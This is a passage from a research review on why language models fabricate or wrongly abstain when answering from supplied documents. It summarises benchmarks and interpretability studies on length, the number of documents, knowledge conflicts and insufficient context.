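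However, people who ask a search assistant a question usually want the truth rather than a faithful summary of an inaccurate web page. Wu and colleagues mention that Google's AI summaries told people to put glue on pizza, presumably after retrieving a joke or a mistake. Their benchmark therefore penalises models for repeating false claims from documents.

A silent correction hides a document's mistake from readers who may need to know about it, such as a lawyer checking a contract. If the document was right and the stored answer wrong, the model introduces an error, and the reader can't tell the difference. This is a real risk, because GPT-4o's stored answers were right for only 47% of the *ClashEval* questions. A silent correction in a synthesis is therefore a fabrication even when it is true. A model can avoid the problem by writing that the article gives 1971 but the landing took place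 in 1969.

### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers have looked inside models for the components that draw on stored knowledge and those that draw on the document. Some of their evidence is correlational, such as the finding that a component is more active when the model fabricates. Stronger evidence comes from changing a component and seeing whether the output changes. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, concludes that a map of where an attention head attends can suggest an explanation, but only an intervention can confirm it.

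In their retrieval-head study, Wu and colleagues ran planted-sentence tests and also asked questions about recent news articles that the model could not have seen in training. Switching off retrieval heads lowered the score by 9.2% in one setting and 23.1% in another, while switching off random other heads made no significant difference. When a model with no heads switched off fabricated an answer, its retrieval heads had failed to activate fully. This correlation links the heads to natural errors but does not show that weak activation caused them.

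Later work supports the intervention result. In *DeCoRe* (2024), the factual consistency of summaries by Llama 3 8B fell sharply as the researchers switched off more retrieval heads. But switching off random heads also caused a gradual, though much more variable, decline, so not all of the damage is specific to retrieval heads. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) used models with retrieval heads switched off to generate a training signal, and improved how four models from three families handled long texts.

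Sun and colleagues measured both sides of the competition in Llama 2 7B as it answered questions, summarised news and turned data into text. For each attention head, they took the 10% of document tokens that received the most attention and computed

context score = cos(e, x)

where e is the average of those tokens' final internal representations, x is the representation of the token being written, and cos is 1 when the two point in the same direction. For each feed-forward layer, they computed

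knowledge score = JSD(q before, q after)

where q is the distribution of next-token probabilities implied by the model's internal state before and after the layer, and JSD (Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how much the two distributions differ.

Of the model's 1,024 heads, 1,006 had a higher average context score in sound responses than in fabricated ones. The later feed-forward layers had higher knowledge scores in fabricated responses. Both findings are correlations, and it is unclear how well the scores measure what their names suggest, as *LUMINA* (2025) points out. For example, a feed-forward layer that changes the next word for grammatical reasons would raise the knowledge score without adding a fact.

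Sun and colleagues then added noise to the attention of "copying heads", which they had identified from the model's weights, and separately amplified the later feed-forward layers. Both changes reduced the probability of sound responses more than the same changes to other heads and layers did. They also tried strengthening the copying heads and weakening the feed-forward layers whenever the scores indicated a likely fabrication. GPT-4o, used as the judge, found fewer fabrications in the resulting text.

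So these components can cause or prevent fabrications, at least in small models, but the experiments don't establish what share of ordinary fabrications they cause. The two studies also differ on where the process fails. Wu and colleagues found that the heads did not activate properly, whereas Sun and colleagues concluded that heads usually attended to the right text and the model lost the information afterwards. Both could be true, since finding one planted sentence is a different task from summarising an article. *InterpDetect* (2025) reuses Sun and colleagues' scores in a detector, and *FACTUM* (2026) uses them as a baseline for its own. Detecting fabrications with these scores does not replicate the causal claim, however.

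Some attention heads also draw on stored knowledge, so attention can't be assigned only to the document and stored knowledge only to feed-forward layers. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) found both "memory heads", which draw on stored knowledge, and "context heads", which draw on the document, in the later layers. Removing context heads increased the use of stored knowledge by 44.0%, and removing memory heads increased the use of context by 38.5%. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) then found that the same component can contribute to the use of both sources. According to Fouilhé and colleagues, heads in that study switched roles when the conflict changed only slightly, so switching off a fixed set may not work reliably. In their own measurements on 31 models, the document's answer and the stored answer separated decisively only in the second half of the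 network.

Interventions on models that process images give similar results. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) used pictures that contradicted common knowledge as the supplied material. Adjusting selected attention heads in one model raised the share of answers that matched stored knowledge to 74%. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) found that some heads promoted fabrications when image and text disagreed, while others reduced them. Switching off the harmful heads all the time worsened performance on inputs without a conflict.

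If the document and stored knowledge compete, a model can become more faithful to the document either by copying more strongly from it or by recalling less. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) compared a model trained to reuse the document's wording with the original model. The trained model's internal representation of the document had hardly changed, but its representation of stored knowledge had changed substantially. The researchers concluded from this difference that the training worked mainly by suppressing stored knowledge, but they did not test this by intervention.

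## Why do errors grow as more material has to be combined?

A disputed date is a conflict between one remembered fact and one passage. Most synthesis involves many facts and often several documents, and models tend to do worse as the material grows. In Vectara's test, for instance, error rates rose with the length of the article. But a larger body of material has more text, often comes in more documents, requires more facts to be combined, and usually leads to a longer answer. Researchers have tried to vary each of these separately, though many of them measured wrong or missing answers rather than fabrications.

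### Longer text

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether longer input by itself makes models less accurate. They took short problems that models mostly solve, such as school mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and inserted unrelated essays between the information and the question. A model could fail because it can't find the information, so they separately asked it to recite the information and the question word for word. With the multiple-choice problems stretched to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 perfectly, but its accuracy in solving them fell by 24.2%.

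The essays might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank space, but accuracy still fell. They then blocked all attention to the filler. The model could attend only to the information and the question, as in the short version, but there was a large gap between their positions. With a gap of 30,000 tokens, Llama's accuracy at adding three values from a list of 50 fell from 97% to 47%, and Mistral 7B's fell from 66% to 32%. Accuracy also dropped, though by less, when the blank space came first and the information was right next to the question.

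Shortening the text recovered most of the lost accuracy. With inputs of about 26,000 tokens, Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 35.5% to 66.7% when it first recited the relevant information and then solved the problem from the recitation alone. This is good evidence that length caused the errors, at least in small models.

Larger commercial models mostly held up better. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o still got every sum right and lost 7 points on school mathematics, where a Gemini model gained 6. A Claude model lost 68 points on the multiple-choice questions, such an outlier that something besides length may be involved. Du and colleagues did not run the recitation test on the commercial models, so some of these losses could come from failing to find the information.

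The experiment measured accuracy, so a wrong answer counted as an error even if the model didn't invent a figure. In one example, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1 and x3 is x2 plus 46. After 25,000 blank tokens, the model correctly worked out that x2 is 100, then wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and could not determine x3.

### More documents

Adding documents normally adds text too, so *More Documents, Same Length* (Levy, Mazor and colleagues, 2025) kept the total length fixed. The study used 2,417 questions that require facts from two to four Wikipedia paragraphs. An example question asks for the average summer temperature in the state that hosted the 1904 Olympics, which requires finding the host city, its state and that state's climate. Each question came with 20 paragraphs, most of which covered related topics but weren't needed. The researchers removed some of the unneeded paragraphs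 and lengthened the remaining ones with more text from the same articles, keeping the useful facts in similar positions.

Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 generally scored 5% to 10% better with fewer documents, and the effect was weaker in their smaller versions. Qwen2 was unaffected. However, when the unneeded paragraphs were random ones from Wikipedia, the larger models scored better with more documents.

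So the number of documents seems to matter less than how closely they resemble one another. The original unneeded paragraphs came from a search for text related to the question, whereas their replacements were the text surrounding the remaining paragraphs. Removing documents therefore also removed passages that the model could mistake for the answer. The score measures how many words the response shares with the correct answer, so it doesn't distinguish fabrications from abstentions.

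In *From Single to Multi*, Belém, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) looked directly at unsupported content in summaries that combine several documents. They used two existing collections, one of news articles and one of conversations, each with 500 documents of about 750 words. GPT-4o had written the documents around lists of specific points, so the researchers knew which points each one contained. From each collection, they made 500 sets each of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 documents, and asked five models to list everything in each set about a given subtopic.

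GPT-4o mini compared each bullet point in the summary with the known points on the subtopic. A bullet that matched none of them counted as a hallucination. The hallucination rate, averaged over the models and set sizes, ranged from 20% to 45% for news and from 52% to 75% for conversations.

The hallucination rate changed little when the number of documents rose from 2 to 10, moving by no more than five percentage points in either direction for most models and by up to 10 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Over the same range, the news sets grew from about 1,800 tokens to 8,600, and the number of relevant points from about five to nine. The summaries covered a much smaller share of those points, so in this test combining more documents mainly produced omissions.

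The high rates also include many bullets that failed for reasons other than fabrication. Belém and colleagues checked more than 700 bullets by hand from summaries of two documents. Most errors were bullets that were too general to be informative or ignored the instructions, for instance by covering a different subtopic. For news, outright fabrications made up 0% to 9% of each model's errors, and distorted details made up 9% to 37%. GPT-4o made 55 errors with the basic prompt. Twelve of them distorted a detail, and none was an outright fabrication. If 30% of a model's bullets fail and a fifth of those failures distort or invent something, then 6% of all its bullets distort or invent something.

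The marking was also lenient because a bullet that only partly matched a known point counted as correct. Counting partial matches as errors changed the results by less than five points for news but by about 30 for conversations.

Errors were more common towards the end of a summary, except in the first few bullets, because models often opened with broad introductory remarks that matched no specific point. GPT-4o and Gemini also tended to finish with one or two "takeaways". For three of the five models, faulty bullets tended to reuse more wording from the last documents than from earlier ones.

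Another version of the task required the models to combine more material, because they had to list only points that appeared in at least two documents. The hallucination rate rose by an average of 10.5 percentage points for news and 4.2 for conversations, and most of the errors in the hand-checked news summaries were points that only one document contained. Each such point may be accurate, but including it in a list of shared findings implies that at least two sources support it, which would mislead a reader looking for corroboration.

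Belém and colleagues altered 250 examples so that the requested subtopic fitted the general theme but none of the documents discussed it, and told the models to write "No insights found" in such cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo still wrote a summary about 79% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 44% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B did best, but even on news it abstained in only 71% of cases. Most models abstained much less often when given more documents, though Llama's rate fell by less than 8%. A larger set probably contains more passages that look close enough to the topic to summarise.

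### More facts to combine

Answering a question such as "Are most of these customer comments positive?" means making a small judgement about every comment and then counting the results. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests models on questions of this kind. One part uses long lists of short texts that a model can easily classify, each with a date and a user number. The questions include which category is the most frequent and whether the mix changed after a certain date. The other part uses transcripts of a role-playing game show, with questions such as how many spells the players cast, and takes its answers from fans who had counted by hand.

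Most models scored below 50% on inputs of 128,000 tokens. To find out which step was failing, Bertsch and colleagues wrote the correct category next to every item in the lists, so the models had little left to do except find the relevant items and count them. The labelled text was nearly the same length as the original and contained the same number of facts. Scores for four models improved by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the improvement did not consistently grow with the length of the list. The models could therefore classify the items but not reliably combine the results.

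Longer lists contain more items, so scores could fall because there are more facts or because the text is longer. Nearly every line of a list matters, whereas much of the text in the test's other part, which uses transcripts, is irrelevant. Yet many models scored about the same on both parts at equal length. This suggests that length accounts for much of the decline, although the comparison is rough because the questions in the two parts differ.

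Combining facts in a chain may be harder than counting them. In the small test of Qwen3-8B described earlier, longer text hurt performance far more when the model had to follow a chain of updates than when it had to find the most common words. Each step in a chain needs the result of the one before, while a missed item in a count changes the total by one.

Low scores on Oolong don't necessarily mean many fabrications. GPT-5.2 scored well below GPT-5 on the lists, largely because it more often declined to answer. The last two rows here are calculated from the share of questions each model attempted and its accuracy on those.

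| Lists of 256,000 tokens | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions attempted | 83% | 32% |
| Correct answers, share of all questions | 37% | 17% |
| Wrong answers, share of all questions | 46% | 15% |

GPT-5.2 gave fewer than half as many correct answers, but only a third as many wrong ones. A user who would otherwise act on a made-up count may prefer GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Pro lost points because, at the same length, it used up its output limit while reasoning and returned nothing for 45% of the questions.

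### Longer answers

Longer answers can be less accurate even when the model has no documents to combine. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people from stored knowledge, varying only the number of words requested. An automatic checker split each response into separate facts and looked for support in Wikipedia and then in Google results. The share of facts with support fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

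The error rate per fact rose from 5.5% in the 100-word biographies to 9.5% in the 500-word ones. If the number of facts grows in proportion to the number of words, the longer biographies contain more than eight times as many errors. Most of that increase comes from having five times as many facts, and the rest from the higher error rate.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the lower reliability to what they call facts exhaustion. A short biography can be limited to the details the model is most confident about, but a longer one also has to include details it is less confident about. As evidence, they found that accuracy fell more when the model kept writing about one subject than when it moved between several.

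A source document can also contain too little material for a long summary, but the evidence for this is less direct. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had small models summarise texts of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. Some summaries were 100 to 200 words long, and others were up to 30% of the length of the source. The researchers split each summary into facts and scored how well the source supported them, from 0 to 1.

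Support was usually weakest at the end of a summary, and it dropped more in long summaries. With a 7,000-token source, Llama 3.1 8B's average score fell from 0.73 in the first fifth of a long summary to 0.62 in the last. Mistral 7B was an exception, with scores of 0.82 and 0.85. In the short summaries, which stayed about the same length, increasing the source from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens barely changed the decline.

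The scoring may exaggerate the problem. It compares each fact with one piece of the source at a time and keeps the best match, so a correct statement that draws on two separate passages can get a low score. Closing sentences often combine several points. But when human-written summaries of news articles were scored the same way, their scores recovered towards the end, so the method probably doesn't explain the whole decline.

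### Right on each fact, wrong on the comparison

All of these tests vary the amount of material, but a model can also fail to draw an inference from just two facts. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* with a benchmark called TrapQA. They paired scientists with similar careers, wrote a description that fitted both, and added one fact that ruled out one of them. In their example, a description of a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" should lead the model to choose Enrico Fermi over Albert Einstein.

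In the main version, the researchers gave the model the description and the two names, with no documents or web search. They also asked separately about the deciding fact for each scientist, to check whether the model could recall it. In a control version, they supplied profiles of both scientists. The table gives results for 2,925 questions. Its last column shows the share of errors in the main version where the model answered both separate questions correctly.

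| | Errors, names only | Errors, profiles supplied | Names-only errors with both facts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 3.4% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 0% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 23.9% | 0.2% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 6.2% | 0% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2, low reasoning | 11.8% | 0% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 10.3% | 0% | 53% |
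| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 2.5% | 0% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 3.1% | 0% | 80% |

Many of the errors did not come simply from gaps in knowledge. With low reasoning, Claude answered both separate questions correctly for 76% of the pairs, but still chose the wrong scientist for 19% of those pairs. Gemini's error rates may be low partly because it helped write the questions.

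The control version is more relevant to supplied material. With the profiles in the context, the models almost never made the mistake, so the names-only error rates don't measure how often models make it when working with documents. But two profiles placed together are much easier to compare than two facts 80 pages apart in a report, and TrapQA does not test how quickly the benefit of having the material in context fades as the facts get further apart.

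A second part of TrapQA is closer to a document task, because the deciding information is always in the prompt. In one of its 500 everyday scenarios, a tester is waiting at an inspection pad to check a trailer's brakes, and the user asks whether to tow the trailer there or walk over without it. One model recommended walking. Error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. The researchers designed the scenarios to make the wrong option tempting, so ordinary requests should cause fewer errors. Still, the results show that a model can draw a conclusion that a short, clear statement in its prompt rules out.

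Hu and colleagues explain both kinds of error by how often the model met each association in training. In simplified form, their result is

P(shortcut) / P(correct) ≳ (f₁ / f₂) × (q₁ / q₂)

where f₁ and f₂ are the training frequencies of the misleading association and the correct one, and q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that each association, once active, produces its own answer. If the misleading association is much more common, it wins.

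The derivation assumes that the rest of the prompt leaves the odds between the two associations unchanged. That can't be true in general, because supplying the profiles removed nearly all the errors. The researchers also had no access to the training data. They measured fame by Wikipedia page views, page length and links instead, and found that the models erred less often, not more, when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. Hu and colleagues suggest that specific associations matter, such as that between a person and an award, but they did not measure how frequent those associations were.

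### A worked case

Suppose four regional offices each send a memo with their fourth-quarter figures for the Halden kettle. A user supplies all four memos and asks which region has the worst return rate. No memo gives a rate, so the model has to work out the rate for each region.

| Region | Sold | Returned | Return rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1,000 | 40 | 4.0% |
| South | 900 | 54 | 6.0% |
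| East | 1,600 | 80 | 5.0% |
| West | 500 | 15 | 3.0% |

The correct answer is South, at 6.0%. Reaching it takes 13 steps: the model has to find eight figures, do four divisions and compare the results. If each step is 99% reliable and errors are independent, the chance that all 13 are right is 0.99¹³, or about 88%. With 12 regions there are 37 steps, and the chance falls to 69%. If the extra text also lowers the reliability of each step to 98%, the chance falls to 47%. The final answer would be right more often than this, because some slips would not change which region comes out worst.

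The model might swap the returns for South and West. West's rate then becomes 54 out of 500, or 10.8%, and the answer given is West. Both 54 and 500 appear in the memos, so a reader who searches for them will find them. Or the model might name East, which had the most returns, without calculating the rates. That would be the kind of shortcut TrapQA tests, since a large number of returns often goes with a high return rate.

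The first mistake can also lead to others. A model that has written "West, at 10.8%" may add that West's rate is more than double the company average of 4.7% and recommend inspecting its warehouse. Both the comparison and the recommendation follow from the false rate, and the memos support neither. If the model had instead got the name of West's manager wrong, the rest of the answer could still be correct.

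### Evidence for the mechanisms

The worked case involves several possible mechanisms, and researchers have tested some of them much more thoroughly than others. One possibility is that attention spreads over competing passages. An attention head divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens in the context according to how well each one matches what it is looking for. Treating each passage as a single item, the share that goes to the right passage is

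eᵃ / (eᵃ + k·eᵇ)

where a is the match score of the right passage and b is the score of each of k competitors. If the right passage scores 3 points higher than the others, it gets 95% of the attention against one competitor but only 51% against 19. If the competitors are unrelated and score 7 points lower, it still gets 98% against 19.

This would explain why related paragraphs did harm in Levy and colleagues' experiment and random ones did not. But they did not measure attention, so their result fits the explanation without confirming it. Attention to the filler can't be the only cause of failure on long texts, because in Du and colleagues' masking experiment accuracy fell even when the filler received no attention at all. Du and colleagues point instead to a bias, acquired in training, towards certain positions.

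Yang and colleagues measured attention and found that as Llama reached the end of a summary, its attention shifted from the source towards the text it had already written, while Mistral's stayed about the same. Llama's summaries also got worse towards the end, and Mistral's mostly did not. This is a correlation based on two models, and the researchers did not change the attention to see whether the errors went away.

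Models are known to attach facts to the wrong person or thing, as in the swap between South and West, but the cause is still largely conjecture. None of these experiments traced how a model links a figure to what it describes. TrapQA's control suggests that such mix-ups are rare when the material describes only two people. They may become more common when there are many similar entries, because the cues that separate them are weaker.

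The idea that a model skips an intermediate result and guesses is also conjecture. Oolong's results fit it, since giving models the category of each item did little to improve their counts. A model that never counts can still produce a believable number, for example by assuming the categories are about equal in size. Extra reasoning effort helped GPT-5 nano with short lists but made little difference beyond 64,000 tokens. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that on short lists the model has room to write out a category for every item. They did not look inside the models, so they can't tell whether a model skipped the count or made mistakes in it. The x3 example shows a third possibility, in which the model works out the intermediate result correctly but doesn't use it.

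### Building on earlier mistakes

Everything a model writes becomes part of its context, so an early error could cause later ones. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in conversations. They wrote 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and coding, and another model asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. Outside coding, a judge looked up the sources cited in the answers and checked whether they existed and supported the claims.

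Errors persisted even when the models had access to the sources. On research questions, web search cut the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims with a false reference from 38.6% to 7.0%. With search, however, the cited source still did not support 29.5% of its claims, and the figure for GPT-5.2 with reasoning was 51.6%. Some of these failures may have occurred because the models could not open PDF papers.

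Hallucination rates rose during the conversation for law, research and medicine, but fell for coding, where the follow-up questions tended to be narrower. Fan and colleagues infer from repeated false references that models build on their own mistakes. For research questions, between 3.7% and 20.5% of the false references in a model's first answer reappeared later. GPT-5.2 without reasoning had the highest share, repeating 34 of 166.

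That is weak evidence for a general cascade. Most of the false references did not reappear, and a model might have repeated some of the others even without seeing its first answer. The follow-up questions may also have been harder. A proper test would correct the false references in the first answer, then compare what the model writes next with what it writes when they are left uncorrected.

Zhao and colleagues ran this kind of test on biographies. They changed details such as the date of birth in the first sentence of a response, then had GPT-4o continue from either the original or the altered version.

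| Share of facts with support | Original opening | Altered opening |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.1% | 83.0% |
| Second sentence | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| All sentences after the first | 90.8% | 91.2% |

The planted errors had almost no effect on what followed. In ordinary biographies, an unsupported fact made another slightly more likely immediately afterwards (a correlation of about 0.1), but the link disappeared after that.

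This doesn't rule out compounding in synthesis, because the facts in a biography are mostly independent. A wrong date of birth doesn't change which films an actor made, whereas a wrong return rate for West changes every comparison and recommendation that uses it. To test this with supplied material, one could plant a false intermediate result in a partly written analysis and check whether the model corrects it from the documents or builds on it.

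## Why does a model answer when the material does not contain the answer?

The kettle memos contained everything needed to work out a return rate, but people also ask about things their documents leave out, often because they haven't read them. The model should then say that the information is missing, but models often answer anyway. GPT-4o, for example, summarised absent subtopics 44% of the time. Only asking the same questions with and without the documents can show whether the documents cause such answers or the model would have guessed anyway.

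### The same questions with and without enough material

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, came closest to such a test. They asked models questions without documents and then with them, and separated the documents that contained enough information from those that did not. They call a context C sufficient for a question Q if

there exists an answer A′ that is plausible for Q given the information in C

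The definition doesn't refer to the correct answer, so a document that gives a wrong date still counts as sufficient. It also excludes guesswork. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The document becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

People labelled a deliberately difficult set of 115 questions in this way. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched 93% of their labels, so the researchers used it to label about 1,450 more questions from three existing collections. The table gives the results for the 115 questions that people labelled.

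| | Wrong, sufficient (63 questions) | Wrong, insufficient (52 questions) | Declined, insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |

All five models had a higher error rate when the information was missing, but with so few questions the difference is clear only for Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude. GPT-4o gave eight wrong answers in each group. The two groups also contain different questions, and those with insufficient documents may simply be harder.

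The comparison with no documents at all is more informative. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without documents and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient ones. These percentages also cover different questions, because the first is for a whole collection and the second is only for the questions in it with insufficient documents. The figures match only one of the three collections, Musique, in which each question requires combining two to four facts and 277 of the 500 questions had insufficient passages. Without documents, Gemma answered 51 of the 500 wrongly. Even if all 51 were among those 277, its error rate on them would have been only 18%, so the insufficient passages more than tripled it.

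That is good evidence that inadequate material can make a model fabricate more. But Gemma was an extreme case. Even when the Musique passages were sufficient, it answered only 23% of the questions correctly, compared with 83% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Joren and colleagues also tested two small models on the same 500 questions from each of two collections, with and without passages. Only some of the passages contained enough information to answer the question.

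| | Wrong, no passages | Wrong, with passages | Declined, no passages | Declined, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Musique | 20.8% | 26.8% | 76.4% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 24.2% | 22.8% | 57.0% | 40.4% |
| Mistral 7B, Musique | 63.6% | 59.4% | 29.8% | 11.8% |
| Mistral 7B, HotpotQA | 60.4% | 44.2% | 7.6% | 9.2% |

Wrong answers increased in only one of the four cases. In that case, the passages led Llama to decline 114 fewer questions, and it gave 84 more right answers and 30 more wrong ones. Mistral guessed so often without passages that adding them could hardly make it worse.

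A model should decline fewer questions when it has documents that contain the answers, so some of the fall in abstentions that the paper treats as a paradox is expected. With documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 52% of questions, down from 84.1%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 18.6%, down from 100%. These figures appear to come from FreshQA, a collection of questions about changing facts, where the documents were sufficient for 77.4% of the questions. A model that declined only when it lacked the information would have declined about 23%. By that standard, Gemini declined slightly too few questions and Claude declined far too many.

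Whether documents raise a model's overall error rate therefore depends on how often they lack the answer. Let u be the share of questions with insufficient documents, and let N, I and S be the model's error rates with no documents, insufficient documents and sufficient documents. The documents increase errors overall when

u·I + (1 − u)·S > N

On the 115 questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error rate is 36.5% when the documents lack the answer and 3.2% when they contain it. If we assume its error rate without documents is 10%, supplying documents would increase its errors only if they lacked the answer for more than about a fifth of the questions.

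A model can answer a question correctly even when the material is insufficient. On the larger collections, the leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of such questions. The researchers believe this was mostly because the models had learned the answers in training. These answers are still fabrications when the user wants to know what the documents contain.

### Tests on newer models

*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating this comparison, using six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Each of its 959 multiple-choice questions offered "Insufficient information" as an option. The models saw each question either by itself, with a sentence that answered it, or with a true sentence about the wrong year, place or person. For example, a question about California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015 might come with the figure for 2016.

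When given the right sentence, the models answered 98.7% of the questions correctly. When given the near miss, on questions they had answered correctly without any context, they chose its wrong answer 29.3% of the time and declined to answer another 12.2% of the time.

Lucky guesses and one unusual model inflate the 29.3%. Among questions that a model answered correctly with the options in three different orders, the rate was about 18%. Without OLMo 2, which the near misses misled far more often than the other models, it was 9.5%. The measure also can't show whether near misses increase errors overall, because it starts from correct answers. It counts the ones that the sentence spoiled but leaves out any wrong guesses that it turned into abstentions.

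Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, tested 39 open models on passages that answered a question. They also tested altered versions, in which they had changed the key information so that the passage no longer answered the question. A model that used only the supplied text would answer from the original passage and decline with the altered one. The study did not test the models without documents.

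| | Answered without the information | Declined despite having it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B, reasoning | 56.6% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, no reasoning | 27.9% | 6.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7% | 8.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, reasoning | 17.3% | 8.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.2% | 48.4% |

Most models answered too readily, and those that declined more often when the material lacked the answer also tended to decline more often when it contained the answer. Of the twelve models that could run with reasoning on or off, ten answered without the information more often with reasoning on. The left-hand column includes answers the models got right from stored knowledge, so it overstates how often they gave false answers.

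Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, found that three small models rarely answered when the material did not contain the answer. The models received the five passages that a search tool ranked highest among those without the answer. When the prompt told them to abstain if the passages were insufficient, they answered at most 3% of the time. Even without that instruction, they answered less than 4% of the time in five of the six combinations of model and question set.

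The models answered far more often, between 14% and 74% of the time, when one passage contained a planted wrong answer. Most of those answers repeated the planted name, so they came from the passage and were not fabrications. But across all the prompts and checks Setiawan tried, 36% of the answers in this condition matched neither the planted name nor the correct one.

Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B. Without the information it needed, the model answered about half of Zhang and colleagues' questions, but at most 1% of Setiawan's when the prompt allowed it to abstain. The format may explain some of the gap, because Setiawan's models had to fill in a field with either "answer" or "abstain". The material also differed, in that Setiawan's passages were on related subjects, while Zhang and colleagues' altered passages still looked much like ones that answered the question. If that difference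 explains the gap, a document that nearly answers the question is riskier than one that is merely on the same topic.

Evidence on closed models is thinner. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), many models filled gaps in the evidence with plausible but unsupported content. Claude Sonnet 4 was good at declining, but its rate of unnecessary abstention was 26%, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 models and found that when the material consisted of several documents and was flawed, even leading models responded correctly less than half the time. Neither larger models nor longer reasoning improved the results.

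*When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed the correct option from multiple-choice clinical questions and offered "insufficient information" as a choice. GPT-5 still picked a medical option 80.8% of the time, and GPT-4o 61.8%. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing an option doesn't remove any facts about the patient, and exam candidates learn to pick the best remaining option.

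No published test appears to repeat all three of Joren and colleagues' conditions on the leading closed models of 2026. The existing tests also score one answer per question, as *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) points out, whereas a request for a report often has several parts. The documents may cover only some of those parts, so a good response has to answer those and decline the rest.

### Trap questions about invented documents

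In the largest study of missing information, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) tested 35 open models on documents about things that don't exist. A program filled a database with invented entities and facts, then used templates to turn it into readable documents. The correct answer to every question was therefore known in advance, so marking needed no judge model.

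The trap questions asked either about an entity that appeared nowhere in the documents or for a detail that a particular document left out. For the three Halden memos, equivalent questions would be how many kettles the Leeds office sold and who signed the finance memo. Because the entities were invented, the models could not have learned the answers in training, so any specific answer about an entity missing from the documents had to be a fabrication.

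The table shows how often some of the models fabricated an answer to a trap question. Roig ran every model at four levels of randomness in token choice, and these are the lowest rates at each length.

| | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.6% | 7.2% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
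| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% | 56.7% | not tested |

At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 had the lowest rate, 1.19%, and the median was roughly 25%. Only seven of the 35 models were below 10%.

At 200,000 tokens, no model stayed below 10%, but Roig tested only 11 models at that length. These did not include the five with the lowest rates at 32,000 tokens, which might have done better. All 11 had a higher rate at 200,000 tokens than at 32,000, with a median rise of about 10 points. A larger collection of documents probably contains more entities that resemble the missing one, just as a larger set of articles contains more near matches for a missing subtopic.

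The study covers no closed models and dates from around the end of 2025, so its rates may not hold for the systems most people use now. The rates also apply only to trap questions, which ask for something the documents lack. If 5 in every 100 questions are of this kind, a model with a 25% rate will fabricate an answer to about one in 80 of all questions for this reason.

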